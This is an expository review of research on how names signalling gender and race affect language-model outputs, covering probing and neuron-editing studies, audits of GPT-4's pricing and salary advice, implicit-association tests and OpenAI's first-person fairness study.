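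They conclude that mirroring cannot account for the results, but these percentages are weak support for that conclusion. Most of the variation between replies comes from differences between the tasks, such as a complaint to a professor and a cover letter for a sailing instructor. Phrasing shifts the average only slightly, so something that explains 8% of the variation could still account for the entire shift. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the phrasing effect passes through the carried-over features, is better evidence. It found that these features accounted for part of the effect on a few measures, but it did not cover the complexity of the request.

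Human raters also found the women-associated rewrites less realistic, scoring them 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated rewrites and 4.37 for real requests. The models may have been responding to wordy or slightly odd requests, so people who really do hedge might get different replies.

### What the probes add

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's weights, so Van Koevering and Field trained their probes on Llama-3.2-3B. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each prompt and trained a probe at every layer. Accuracy was highest at layer 5 for both cues, at 0.988 for phrasing and 0.717 for the gender of the sign-off name. They conclude that the network encodes both cues but only phrasing influences its output.

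The evidence for the first half of that conclusion comes from two different models. The probes found gender in Llama-3.2-3B, and the test with names found no effect in GPT-4. A name might influence a small model's replies but not a larger one's, or the reverse.

The method also accounts for part of the gap between 0.988 and 0.717. A name takes up one or two tokens, while hedges and collective words run through the whole request. Averaging over all the tokens therefore dilutes the name much more than the phrasing, and a probe trained at the name might have done far better. But the experiment used only 20 names, so unless the test prompts contained names missing from the training prompts, the probe could have learned to recognise individual names rather than a general direction for gender.

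All the probes were at chance at layer 0, before any processing, which is puzzling. The two styles use noticeably different words, and an average of the starting numbers still reflects which words a prompt contains. A probe at layer 0 should therefore be able to tell the styles apart, as should a simple word count. Until someone explains this result, it is hard to accept the claim that information about phrasing first emerges at layer 1.

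Van Koevering and Field also suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender, because both probes peak at the same layer. But a layer holds information about the whole prompt, and they describe the two kinds of information as lying in largely separate directions within it. A better test would be to apply the phrasing probe to names. If the direction that separates "maybe we could" from "write" also separated Lisa from Robert, that would be some evidence of a shared representation of gender.

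The patching experiment tested only phrasing. Copying activations from the men-associated version of a request into the women-associated version changed the predicted next token most in layers 0 to 7. This is unsurprising, because a patch at that depth replaces nearly all the model's information about the wording. Steering at layer 5 had a more specific effect: a moderate push towards women-associated phrasing made the model hedge more. A push twice as strong produced strings of repeated words, so the direction evidently overlaps with others that the model needs to produce coherent text.

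### Race, places and surnames

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for single neurons that represent race and ethnicity. They trained probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from clinical notes. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed list of numbers to the running total, scaled by how active the neuron is. Hu and colleagues searched the last four layers for neurons whose lists pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. To interpret a neuron, they looked up which words its list makes more probable, a technique called the logit lens.

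Few of these neurons represented race alone. Some promoted group labels such as "Asian" or "Black", while others promoted places, languages or names. One in Llama-3.1-8B promoted Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, one in Qwen2.5-7B promoted Nguyen together with Vietnam, and one in Mistral-7B promoted Giovanni and Francesco together with Italy. Some neurons also promoted words tied to stereotypes or history. Neurons that Hu and colleagues linked to Native Americans promoted "colonial" in all three models, and one neuron in Qwen promoted "African" along with "slavery".

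Probes that Hu and colleagues trained on explicit mentions of race found different words from probes trained on indirect cues, such as a patient's need for an interpreter. For White patients, the probes trained on indirect cues found words related to Russia and eastern Europe, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in the notes. A probe's direction depends on its training examples, so a direction labeled "White" may be closer to "Russian speaker" in some datasets.

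Hu and colleagues then asked the models to choose a patient's race from notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To correct such errors, they made the neurons they had found subtract five times what they would normally add. On the notes that each model had got wrong, editing the neurons tied to explicit racial terms removed the most common wrong label in all three models. After this edit, Qwen labelled all of its notes correctly, Mistral 75% and Llama about 80%, though Qwen and Mistral had made only 36 and 21 errors. Editing the neurons tied to countries and languages left many of the wrong labels in place. Stronger editing did not solve the problem, because at four times the strength 63% of Qwen's answers were "Unknown".

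Even the successful edits may have changed less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues selected neurons that promote words such as "Asian" just before the output. Reversing them may stop the model from writing the word without affecting the inference that led to it. The experiment did not test whether the same edits would change a diagnosis or a treatment. In Llama, the neurons for indirect Asian cues were also more active than those for direct cues, yet editing them had less effect, which suggests that a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its influence.

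Gender may be easier to locate than race. Ahsan and colleagues (2025), cited in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), studied models that write short patient histories. They found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers, where patching could reliably change it, while information about race was more spread out.

### Removing a stereotype but keeping the name

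If a model used the same features to recognise a group and to stereotype it, removing the stereotype would also remove the model's ability to recognise the group. A translator or a search engine may need to use the fact that Lisa is usually a woman's name. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether recognition and stereotyping can be separated in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

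Shan and Mueller gave the model lists of names and lists of professions and had it assign a race or gender to each item. It assigned the correct race to 94.9% of the names and the correct gender to 87.3%. Professions have no correct race or gender, so Shan and Mueller measured how far the model's choices departed from an even split between groups. This measure counts any uneven split as bias, even one that matches the real workforce.

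To find what to remove, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by estimated effect on the model's answer and set the top 100 in each layer to zero. Removing the features that mattered most for matching names to races reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, the same method reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly raised accuracy on names.

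Recognition and stereotyping are therefore at least partly separate in this model, but about two-thirds of the measured racial bias and nearly all of the gender bias remained. The model's choices moved closer to an even split for engineers and developers, but further from it for janitors and carpenters.

The same method increased bias for education. When Shan and Mueller removed the features that most affected the model's guesses about which degree a job requires, the guesses converged towards a bachelor's degree and the measured bias rose by 75.5%. Removing features that were merely correlated with education levels reduced it by about 31%. Anyone removing a bias this way has to test the edit on each characteristic and task separately, and the same applies to removing race and gender directions from a model that screens job applicants.

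### What a model stores about its user

Even if a user never gives a name, the conversation contains other cues. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations, playing users with a given characteristic. They ended each one with the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is", or its equivalent for another characteristic, and trained the probe on the activations at the last word. Accuracy was 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the model has an internal "user model".

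Garg later trained classifiers on the wording of the same conversations, without using any language model's activations, and they scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.96. For gender, the probe closed about a quarter of the gap between the wording classifier's score and a perfect one, an improvement within the margin of error. The role-played users had made their characteristics obvious, so the probes' accuracy cannot show that the model infers anything beyond the words, though it may still have a picture of the user.

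Steering provides separate evidence, to which Garg's baseline does not apply. Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards one group or another while the model answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the characteristic. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the activations were pushed towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. The directions can therefore influence the content of answers, including facts that should be the same for everyone. But the researchers moved the activations themselves, and an ordinary conversation may not move them as far.

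Chen and colleagues' conversations mixed stated characteristics with stereotypes. To avoid this, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either stated a characteristic, such as being 16 years old, or gave no information. They then tested the probes on template conversations about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypical of a group. When the topics were stereotypical of Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

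The models' direct answers hardly changed. When asked "What is my race?" after such a conversation, they named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. Their responses to indirect questions showed more stereotyping. For example, when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

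In some conversations, the stereotypes outweighed what users had said about themselves. For some groups, including non-binary users and White users, the probe on Gemma predicted the identity stereotypically linked to the topics instead of the one users had stated. Llama kept stated identities better, but its probe still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. Steering the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected this. When users had not stated an identity, steering towards "no information" did not help, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

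The probe results also have a less troubling interpretation. A conversation about miso soup is bound to activate associations with Asia, and a probe trained on the word "Asian" may respond to those associations even if the model has inferred nothing about the user. The festival story is stronger evidence of such an inference than the probe results, because the association appeared in an answer about the user.

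Real conversations contain fewer and weaker cues. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used more than 34,000 conversations by people who had reported their own characteristics. Probes on the later layers of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B usually beat guessing, but only slightly. The researchers also asked the much larger Kimi K2.6 to infer seven characteristics. It did better than always choosing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

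They also added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the end of the conversations. The largest significant gap between groups in the recommended salary was about $570, while recommendations in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the recommended salary depended more on whether that conversation was about job hunting or travel than on the user's age or gender.

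## Advice that changes with the name of the person discussed

People also ask chatbots for advice about others, such as a seller or a job candidate, and the person's name may be nearly all the model is told about them. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) measured how much the name changes such advice. The study used the 40 first names that respondents in an earlier survey of Americans most consistently read as Black or White, ten for each combination of race and gender. It gave every Black first name the surname Washington and every White one Becker.

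The names went into 14 requests, each of which called for a number. The requests asked what to offer the person for a bicycle, a car or a house, how likely the person was to win a chess game or one of three elections, where a new athlete would rank in one of four sports, and what starting salary to offer a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. Each request had three versions: one with no details, one with a description, and one with a description and a relevant figure, such as a car's book value. Salinas and colleagues ran these 42 templates 100 times with each name, which produced 168,000 answers from GPT-4, their main model. These are its average answers to three of the requests:

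| Request | Details in the prompt | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | None | $61 | $81 | $86 | $226 |
| | Make, model and year | $336 | $332 | $340 | $351 |
| | Also a book value of $500 | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |
| Offer for a house | None | $319,690 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $360,700 |
| | Size and city | $280,685 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $296,336 |
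| | Also an online price of $500,000 | $449,450 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,750 |
| Salary for a lawyer | None | $79,375 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $82,485 |
| | Years of experience | $64,370 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $71,715 |
| | Also a previous salary of $128,000 | $129,730 | $129,460 | $129,195 | $128,785 |

When the prompt gave no details, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 for a White man's bicycle and $61 for a Black woman's. For cars, it suggested 14% more for sellers with White names ($18,718) than for those with Black names ($16,410). Other racial gaps were small or favored Black names. Software developers with Black names got slightly higher salary suggestions ($75,828, compared with $74,488), and forecasts for Black and White election candidates differed by at most two points unless the prompt mentioned campaign funds.

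Salinas and colleagues then converted all the answers except those about sports to a common scale. On average, Black women's names received by far the least favourable answers, though not in every case. For example, when the prompt included a description, GPT-4 offered Black men the least for a house and White women the least for a car.

The sports requests were separate because the researchers wrote them to bring out stereotypes that favour Black athletes. When the prompt described the players' skills, GPT-4 ranked basketball players with Black names around 16th out of 100 newcomers and those with White names around 22nd. It gave White names no advantage in lacrosse, which has few Black players.

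All the Black names share the surname Washington and all the White names share Becker, so an effect specific to either surname would look like an effect of race. The models are also old. This version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023, and the other five models came out in 2024 or earlier. Salinas and colleagues report larger gaps in those five models overall, but GPT-4o's bicycle offers ranged only from $144 for Black women to $197 for White men. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would suggest.

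### Why a figure in the prompt closes most gaps

A used bicycle might cost $30 or $3,000. The prompt required a reply with only a number, so GPT-4 could not answer that the price depends on the bicycle. When the range of reasonable answers is this wide, even a weak association between a name and money can change the estimate substantially.

Yes-or-no questions can miss differences that numerical answers would show. Suppose a name lowers a model's rating of a candidate from 72 to 70, and the model recommends everyone above 60. An audit of its recommendations would find no difference. Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers partly for this reason, and they suspect that an earlier audit with yes-or-no answers was too coarse to detect differences.

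The effect of adding details can be approximated as a weighted average:

estimate = w × value suggested by the details + (1 − w) × guess from the name

If the details suggest the same value for everyone, the gap between two names is the gap between the two guesses multiplied by 1 − w, the weight on the guess from the name. For bicycles, the gap between White men's and Black women's names was $165 with no details, $15 with the make, model and year, and $3 with a book value. On this rough model, the guess from the name had about 9% of the weight in the second version and 2% in the third.

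In chess and sports, GPT-4 gave the same answer for every group when the prompt included a relevant figure. With only a description of the player's skill, GPT-4 gave men an 85% chance of winning the chess game and women 79%. When the prompt included the players' ratings, 1800 and 1600, GPT-4 gave every group 76%. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)), which is also 76%. The sports prompts mentioned that similar players had ranked between 40th and 50th, and GPT-4 answered 45th every time.

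Adding a description to the prompt can widen a gap because the same details may suggest different values for different names. With no details, GPT-4's average offers for houses with Black and White sellers were within 1% of each other. When the prompt described a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, the average offer was $26,818 higher for White sellers. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot, which means it had used the name as evidence about location. For lawyers, the gap in favour of men's names grew from $3,638 with no details to $5,235 when the prompt gave everyone three years of experience.

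Adding a figure to the prompt did not always prevent racial gaps. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for city council the same 43% chance of winning. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the forecasts rose to 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White ones. The model still had to judge how much the money would help each candidate. That cannot fully explain the gap, because mentioning campaign funds produced almost no gap in the races for mayor and senator. A small gap also remained for cars, where White sellers got 1.2% more even when the prompt included a book value.

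Salinas and colleagues call a figure such as a previous salary an anchor. The lawyers in their prompts all had the same previous salary, but in real use an anchor could reproduce an existing inequality. If women's previous salaries are lower on average, a model that stays close to them will suggest lower offers for women. An audit that gives both names the same salary will not detect this.

### Salary targets from newer models

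Models from 2025 and 2026 still suggested different numbers for men and women in response to open-ended questions. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times to suggest a salary target for job candidates with identical qualifications. They signalled gender with first names and matching pronouns, so the results do not isolate the effect of the name. All the names were typically White.

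Every model recommended a higher target for men, by an average of $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Born and colleagues advise against relying on the overall average of $5,820 because it depends on how much weight each model gets. The models also recommended wider negotiating ranges for men.

The same models ranked 25 terms a candidate could negotiate, in response to prompts that did not mention children or a partner. The odds of a higher ranking for women than for men were 2.32 times as high for remote work, 2.26 times as high for parental leave, and 0.61 times as high for stock options. Born and colleagues had 500 Americans rate how strongly each term suggests a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The terms the models ranked higher for women were mostly those the raters linked to caregiving, and the correlation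 had a magnitude of 0.71.

### Base rate or stereotype?

By Bayes' rule, a name can justify a gap in advice no larger than the real difference between the groups. This limits the defence that groups do differ on average and that a model with little else to go on should use the base rate, meaning how common or how large something is in the person's group. For GPT-4's bicycle offers to be correct, the bicycles that White men sell would have to be worth at least 3.7 times as much as those that Black women sell. Some difference is plausible because average wealth differs, but a factor of 3.7 seems far too large, and Salinas and colleagues did not compare the offers with real sales. GPT-4 also offered Black men more than White men for a house when the prompt included no details about it, but less when the prompt included the size and city. It is hard to think of a fact about house prices that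 would justify both.

The base rate also has to be relevant to the question. Women's average pay is evidence about what a woman is likely to earn, but a candidate who asks for a salary target wants to know how much an employer might pay for their qualifications. If employers offer women less, a lower target may be realistic, but women who follow the advice will help preserve the gap by asking for less.

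Preferences are a harder case. Born and colleagues accept that women may value flexible work more on average, in which case the models' rankings could be good predictions. But they argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, citing research in which the gender difference shrank once people saw how much later pay family-friendly terms would cost them.

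Salinas and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests safer investments to members of racial minorities, who have less wealth on average and for whom low-risk investments may be better. They think this difference could be defensible, but only if someone has deliberately chosen it after weighing the benefits against stigma and paternalism. American disparate impact law similarly requires a sound justification for practices that disadvantage a group. In a conversation, though, a model usually has little reason to guess from a name, because it can ask whether someone has savings or children and get much better evidence.

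A model's response to new information also helps to distinguish a stereotype from a bad guess based on averages, because only a stereotype should persist when the model gets better evidence. GPT-4's bicycle gap nearly vanished once the prompt gave the make and model, so it looks more like a bad guess. The gender gap for lawyers looks more like a stereotype, because it widened even though every candidate had the same experience.

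### Judgements that a name should not affect

The base-rate defence is weakest when the name has almost no bearing on the right answer. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* describes such an experiment, run on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. Researchers increasingly use models to label large collections of text, for example by tone or by the writer's personality. In the experiment, the models read short introductions such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." and judged whether a trait was more likely than not to be true of the person.

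Each introduction appeared with a White name and with an Arab, Asian, Black or Hispanic name of the same gender. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority names minus the share for the White names. These are some of the results from about four million answers:

| Names | Trait | Average gap, in points | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
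| Black | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| Black | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Asian | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 of 19 | 4 |
| Asian | Confident | −3.6 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
| Hispanic | Poor | +2.2 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| Hispanic | Science or technology background | −2.7 | 18 of 19 | 2 |
| Arab | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| Arab | Angry | −2.4 | 18 of 19 | 3 |

The gaps are small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, trait and group, only 116 remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The main evidence for a real pattern is how often the models agree on the direction of a gap. If each model's direction were a coin toss, 18 or more of the 19 would almost never agree on a given trait. But the models were trained on overlapping text and were given the same names, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be.

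The names themselves could explain some of the gaps. The researcher used a language model to find names especially distinctive of each group, so more ordinary names might have smaller effects. The Black list includes Earnestine, Hattie and Mable, which also suggest an older person, and the Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh, which are not typically Arab names. Names from all four minority groups scored lower than White names on self-discipline, but every comparison used the same 40 White names, so a quirk of those names could produce all four gaps.

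The pattern also only partly matches common stereotypes. Higher ratings for intelligence and lower ratings for confidence fit a familiar stereotype of Asian Americans, but lower ratings for self-discipline do not. Models also rated people with Arab names as less angry, which doesn't fit common stereotypes either.

Using base rates is easiest to defend for poverty, because it is more common among Hispanic Americans than among White Americans. But well under half of either group is poor. The question was whether the person was more likely than not to be poor, and the introductions avoided words about money, so a reader who relied on base rates would answer "no" for both names.

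Hiring was the main exception to the lower ratings. All 19 models rated people with Arab or Black names as more hireable than people with White names, possibly because post-training had overcorrected a well-known bias. An audit of hiring alone would have found an advantage for these groups and missed their lower ratings for self-discipline. A six-point gap on that trait may not matter for a single person, but a researcher who used these ratings to compare groups could report a difference that came entirely from the names.

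### How far name preferences depend on the sentence

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* tested models by having them choose between two names to fill a blank in one of 30 sentences. The names came from the 500 most popular American boys' and girls' names of the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the pairs matched on gender and differed in decade, and the other half matched on decade and differed in gender. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, all small enough to run on a local computer. The paper lists different versions of two of them in different places.

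Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to prefer women's names, older names and popular names. Three of the five models preferred typically White names, and the other two had a slight preference in the opposite direction. The order of the names had a larger effect than any of these. With other factors held equal, the odds of choosing the first name ranged from 2.5 to 1 up to 22 to 1, depending on the model. If an audit had always put the White name first, this preference for the first option would have looked like a very large racial bias.

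The preferences also changed with the sentence. The sentence "recently got in a fight with a spouse" drew more women's names than average, while one about a new director managing ten teams drew older names. A sentence about friends playing with their toys showed less bias. The researchers conclude that the sentence amplifies existing preferences but does not create them. Their averages support this only weakly, because the results depend on which 30 sentences the researchers happened to write.

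Some of these preferences are also reasonable inferences. People with names popular in the 1980s are the right age to celebrate a 45th birthday or attend a 20-year school reunion, and people with names from the 2010s mostly are not. Several of the sentences describe adult life, so a general preference for older names is partly a correct use of base rates. But in the sentence about the fight, a woman's name is no more likely to be right than a man's, because a fight between spouses usually involves one man and one woman.

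### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

A model may avoid openly biased answers and still link names to stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. In one, GPT-4 recognised 98% of the time that a question about a person did not contain enough information to answer. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models an untimed version of the Implicit Association Test. The models had to write one of two names or group labels, such as Julia or Ben, next to each word in a list.

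To score an answer about family and office words, they added the share of Julia's words that were about family to the share of Ben's words that were about the office, and subtracted 1:

bias = (family words given to Julia ÷ all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben ÷ all words given to Ben) − 1

A score of 1 means the model sorted every word according to the stereotype, 0 means no overall pattern, and −1 means it sorted every word against the stereotype. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities. The score for that answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

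The models' average scores showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The strongest racial associations involved the word "black". In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Associations with African and Arab names were weaker, and the models showed no bias with Asian and Hispanic names. Results for the words "black" and "white" are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a name.

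The test also makes a weak association look strong. The model has to write a name next to every word, and Julia and Ben differ only in what their names suggest. A model that leans only slightly towards Julia for "wedding" may still choose Julia nearly every time. The score thus reflects how consistently the model leans in one direction more than how strongly.

Bai and colleagues found a similar effect in decisions. When GPT-4 had to assign Julia and Ben to lead one workshop on weddings and one on management, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. Its answers were less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study humanities. An audit may therefore find more bias when a model must choose between two people than when it assesses each one separately,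 so the test should match how people will use the model.

Bai and colleagues also checked whether the associations predicted decisions. For each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high. For Chilean surnames, by contrast, associations barely predicted decisions. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, and Bai and colleagues had written the decisions to match the word lists. The model may have made decisions that fit the associations it had just given, such as linking Ben to "management". The models are also old, since the tests ran in early 2024.

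Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used a method closer to the timed human test. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and measured the length of this reasoning in place of response time. Each prompt listed men's and women's names and words about careers and families. In one version, they told the model to categorise men as "career" and women as "family", and in the other they reversed this. The model then had to categorise a single name, such as Steve.

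In ten tests adapted from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), on subjects including race, gender, age and flowers, four of the five models usually wrote more when the instruction went against the common association. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average in those cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse on most of the race and gender tests. It mentioned "IAT" in about 16% of its reasoning, but Lee and Lai found that recognising the test did not explain the reversal.

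Some models refused some of the tasks, nearly all of them about race. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% were of instructions that went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's were of instructions that followed it. A safety measure that makes a model decline such tasks can therefore favour either the stereotype or its opposite.

It is less clear that longer reasoning amounts to bias. All five models also wrote more when told to link flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which suggests that they need more steps to follow any instruction that conflicts with a familiar pattern. Lee and Lai's instructions also set the right answer, so the test does not show whether a model would treat Steve and Lisa differently when free to choose.

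Reasoning can also weaken the associations a model expresses. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bias on association tests fell by up to 91% in some settings when models reasoned before answering. The reduction varied with the model and the stereotype, so auditors need to test a model with the reasoning setting its users will have.

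## ChatGPT's answers to users with different names

A name can also belong to the person asking the question. If Mary and John each ask a chatbot for career ideas, it might suggest nursing to her and medicine to him. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness". Most earlier research measured third-person fairness, which is fairness towards people whom a system ranks or assesses, such as job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's models, suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit some of the high-stakes automated decisions that third-person studies simulate.

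### How a chatbot comes to hold a name

Users sometimes reveal their names incidentally, for example by pasting in a résumé for the chatbot to revise. Some chatbots, such as Inflection's Pi, ask every user for their first name. ChatGPT's Memory feature can save a name and other details from one chat for use in later ones unless the user turns it off. The most common memory contains only the user's name. Users can also write a profile of themselves, called Custom Instructions. When Eloundou and colleagues published their study in October 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

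A stored name therefore accompanies many requests that have nothing to do with it. For example, a user might mention her name in March while drafting a letter, then ask for a fairy tale in June. She did not mention her name to tell ChatGPT what the story should contain.

### Replaying real requests under other names

Researchers usually write the prompts for a name audit themselves, so their results don't show how often the effects occur in ordinary use. Eloundou and colleagues instead used 1.1 million English requests that subscribers sent to ChatGPT between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. They removed personal information and included only chats they had permission to analyse. The examples they published or showed to human raters came from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat.

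The researchers kept the first message of each chat and had a model answer it as if the user had a different stored name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. The method therefore misses any effect that builds up over a long exchange, including effects of what a model may infer about the user from earlier messages.

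The study covered six OpenAI models and 350 first names typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. When comparing racial groups, the researchers matched the names on gender. They supplied the names in two ways, as a saved memory and as a line in the user's profile, such as "My name is Ashley." The gender bias they measured with the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, so bias was high or low in the same places with either method, although the correlation does not show that the levels were equal.

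A language model also sorted the requests into 66 common tasks, such as creating a résumé, within nine broader domains. These tasks cover only about a third of all requests, so the researchers also measured bias on a random sample. Outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same chats, which are private, but Eloundou and colleagues published the hidden instructions that give OpenAI's models a user's profile, so anyone can run the same test on public chats.

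### A language model as the grader

Because the answers were open-ended text, Eloundou and colleagues had a language model compare them. It scored them on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The researchers also compared how often the ChatGPT models refused requests.

To look for stereotypes, the researchers gave the grader a request and two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without indicating which was which. The grader had to choose which arrangement would represent a harmful stereotype: answer 1 for a woman and answer 2 for a man, the reverse, or neither.

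The researchers hid the names to correct a problem in an earlier version of the test. When they had told the grader which answer went to which group, it labelled nearly every difference, however trivial, a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same label after they swapped the groups, which contradicted the first result. In the final version, the grader had to infer which answer fitted which group. The researchers also ran every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because graders can favour whichever comes first.

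The researchers filtered out the small fraction of requests and answers that stated a name or implied a gender or race, since these would have revealed the grouping. This makes the grading fairer, but it may also have removed some of the clearest effects of the name, such as answers that assume the user is a wife or a husband.

To check the grader, Eloundou and colleagues gave people similar instructions and the same pairs of answers from public chats. Equal numbers of men and women rated gender stereotypes, and a racially balanced group rated racial stereotypes. The correlation between the grader's ratings and people's average ratings was strong for gender and weaker, though still statistically significant, for race.

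A grader whose ratings correlate strongly with people's can still report too few or too many harms overall, because the correlation shows only that it ranks pairs much as people do. The correlation is also with people's average ratings, and individuals differ over what counts as harmful.

The researchers also used the grader to find differences they had not thought to look for. They gave it batches of answers and prompted it to suggest features that differed between groups, such as simpler language or a story with a female protagonist. The grader merged similar suggestions and checked every answer for each remaining feature, and the researchers kept the features whose frequency differed significantly between groups. For some features, the grader was consistent with itself but reported differences that human raters did not see.

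### Subtracting the reverse stereotypes

Chatbots usually give different answers to the same request if it is repeated. One request in the LMSYS collection asked for five projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested education projects and sometimes engineering ones. If a woman happened to get education projects and a man engineering ones, the grader might report a harmful stereotype even though the names had no influence.

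Eloundou and colleagues account for chance differences between answers by using a net rate, which is the share of pairs that match a gender stereotype minus the share that reverse it. Suppose that half the answers are about education and half about engineering, whatever the user's name. In 25% of random pairs, the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens. The net rate is therefore zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

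Now suppose that the name does matter, and that education projects make up 60% of answers to women and 40% of answers to men. The stereotyped combination occurs in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and the reverse in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a net rate of 20%. This is also the difference between 60% and 40%, and the two always match when there are only two kinds of answer and the grader marks every mixed pair. If *w* is the share of women who get education projects and *m* the share of men:

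net rate = w(1 − m) − (1 − w)m = w − m

For the whole study, the researchers averaged the net rate over all the requests.

The subtraction removes random variation only on average, so measuring a small effect takes many pairs. If 1.05% of pairs are stereotyped and 0.95% are the reverse, the net rate is 0.1%. Auditors would need about 80,000 independent pairs for that rate to be twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. A test with a few hundred pairs would almost certainly be too small to detect it.

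False alarms also cancel if they are equally common in both directions, but missed stereotypes still shrink the net rate. A grader that detected only half of the stereotyped pairs and half of the reverse ones would report half the true net rate. A stereotype on one request can also offset an anti-stereotype on another. Eloundou and colleagues rarely found requests on which a model went against the stereotype, so this offsetting probably made little difference to their results.

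For the ECE request, ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering projects differed between the names when the user asked for "5" projects. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the mix changed completely and became the same for both names. An audit with only a few prompts could find a bias or miss it depending on such details of wording.

### What the 2024 study found

Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in answer quality between men's and women's names, or between names typical of different racial groups. This result covers only names. They cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a profile described the user as having limited English or little education, which a name indicates much less strongly.

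In a random sample of English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of response pairs for every model. ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, or 150,000 in every million. At a net rate of 0.1%, about 150 of those chats would have included a more stereotyped answer because of the gender the name suggested. This would rarely affect any one person, but ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

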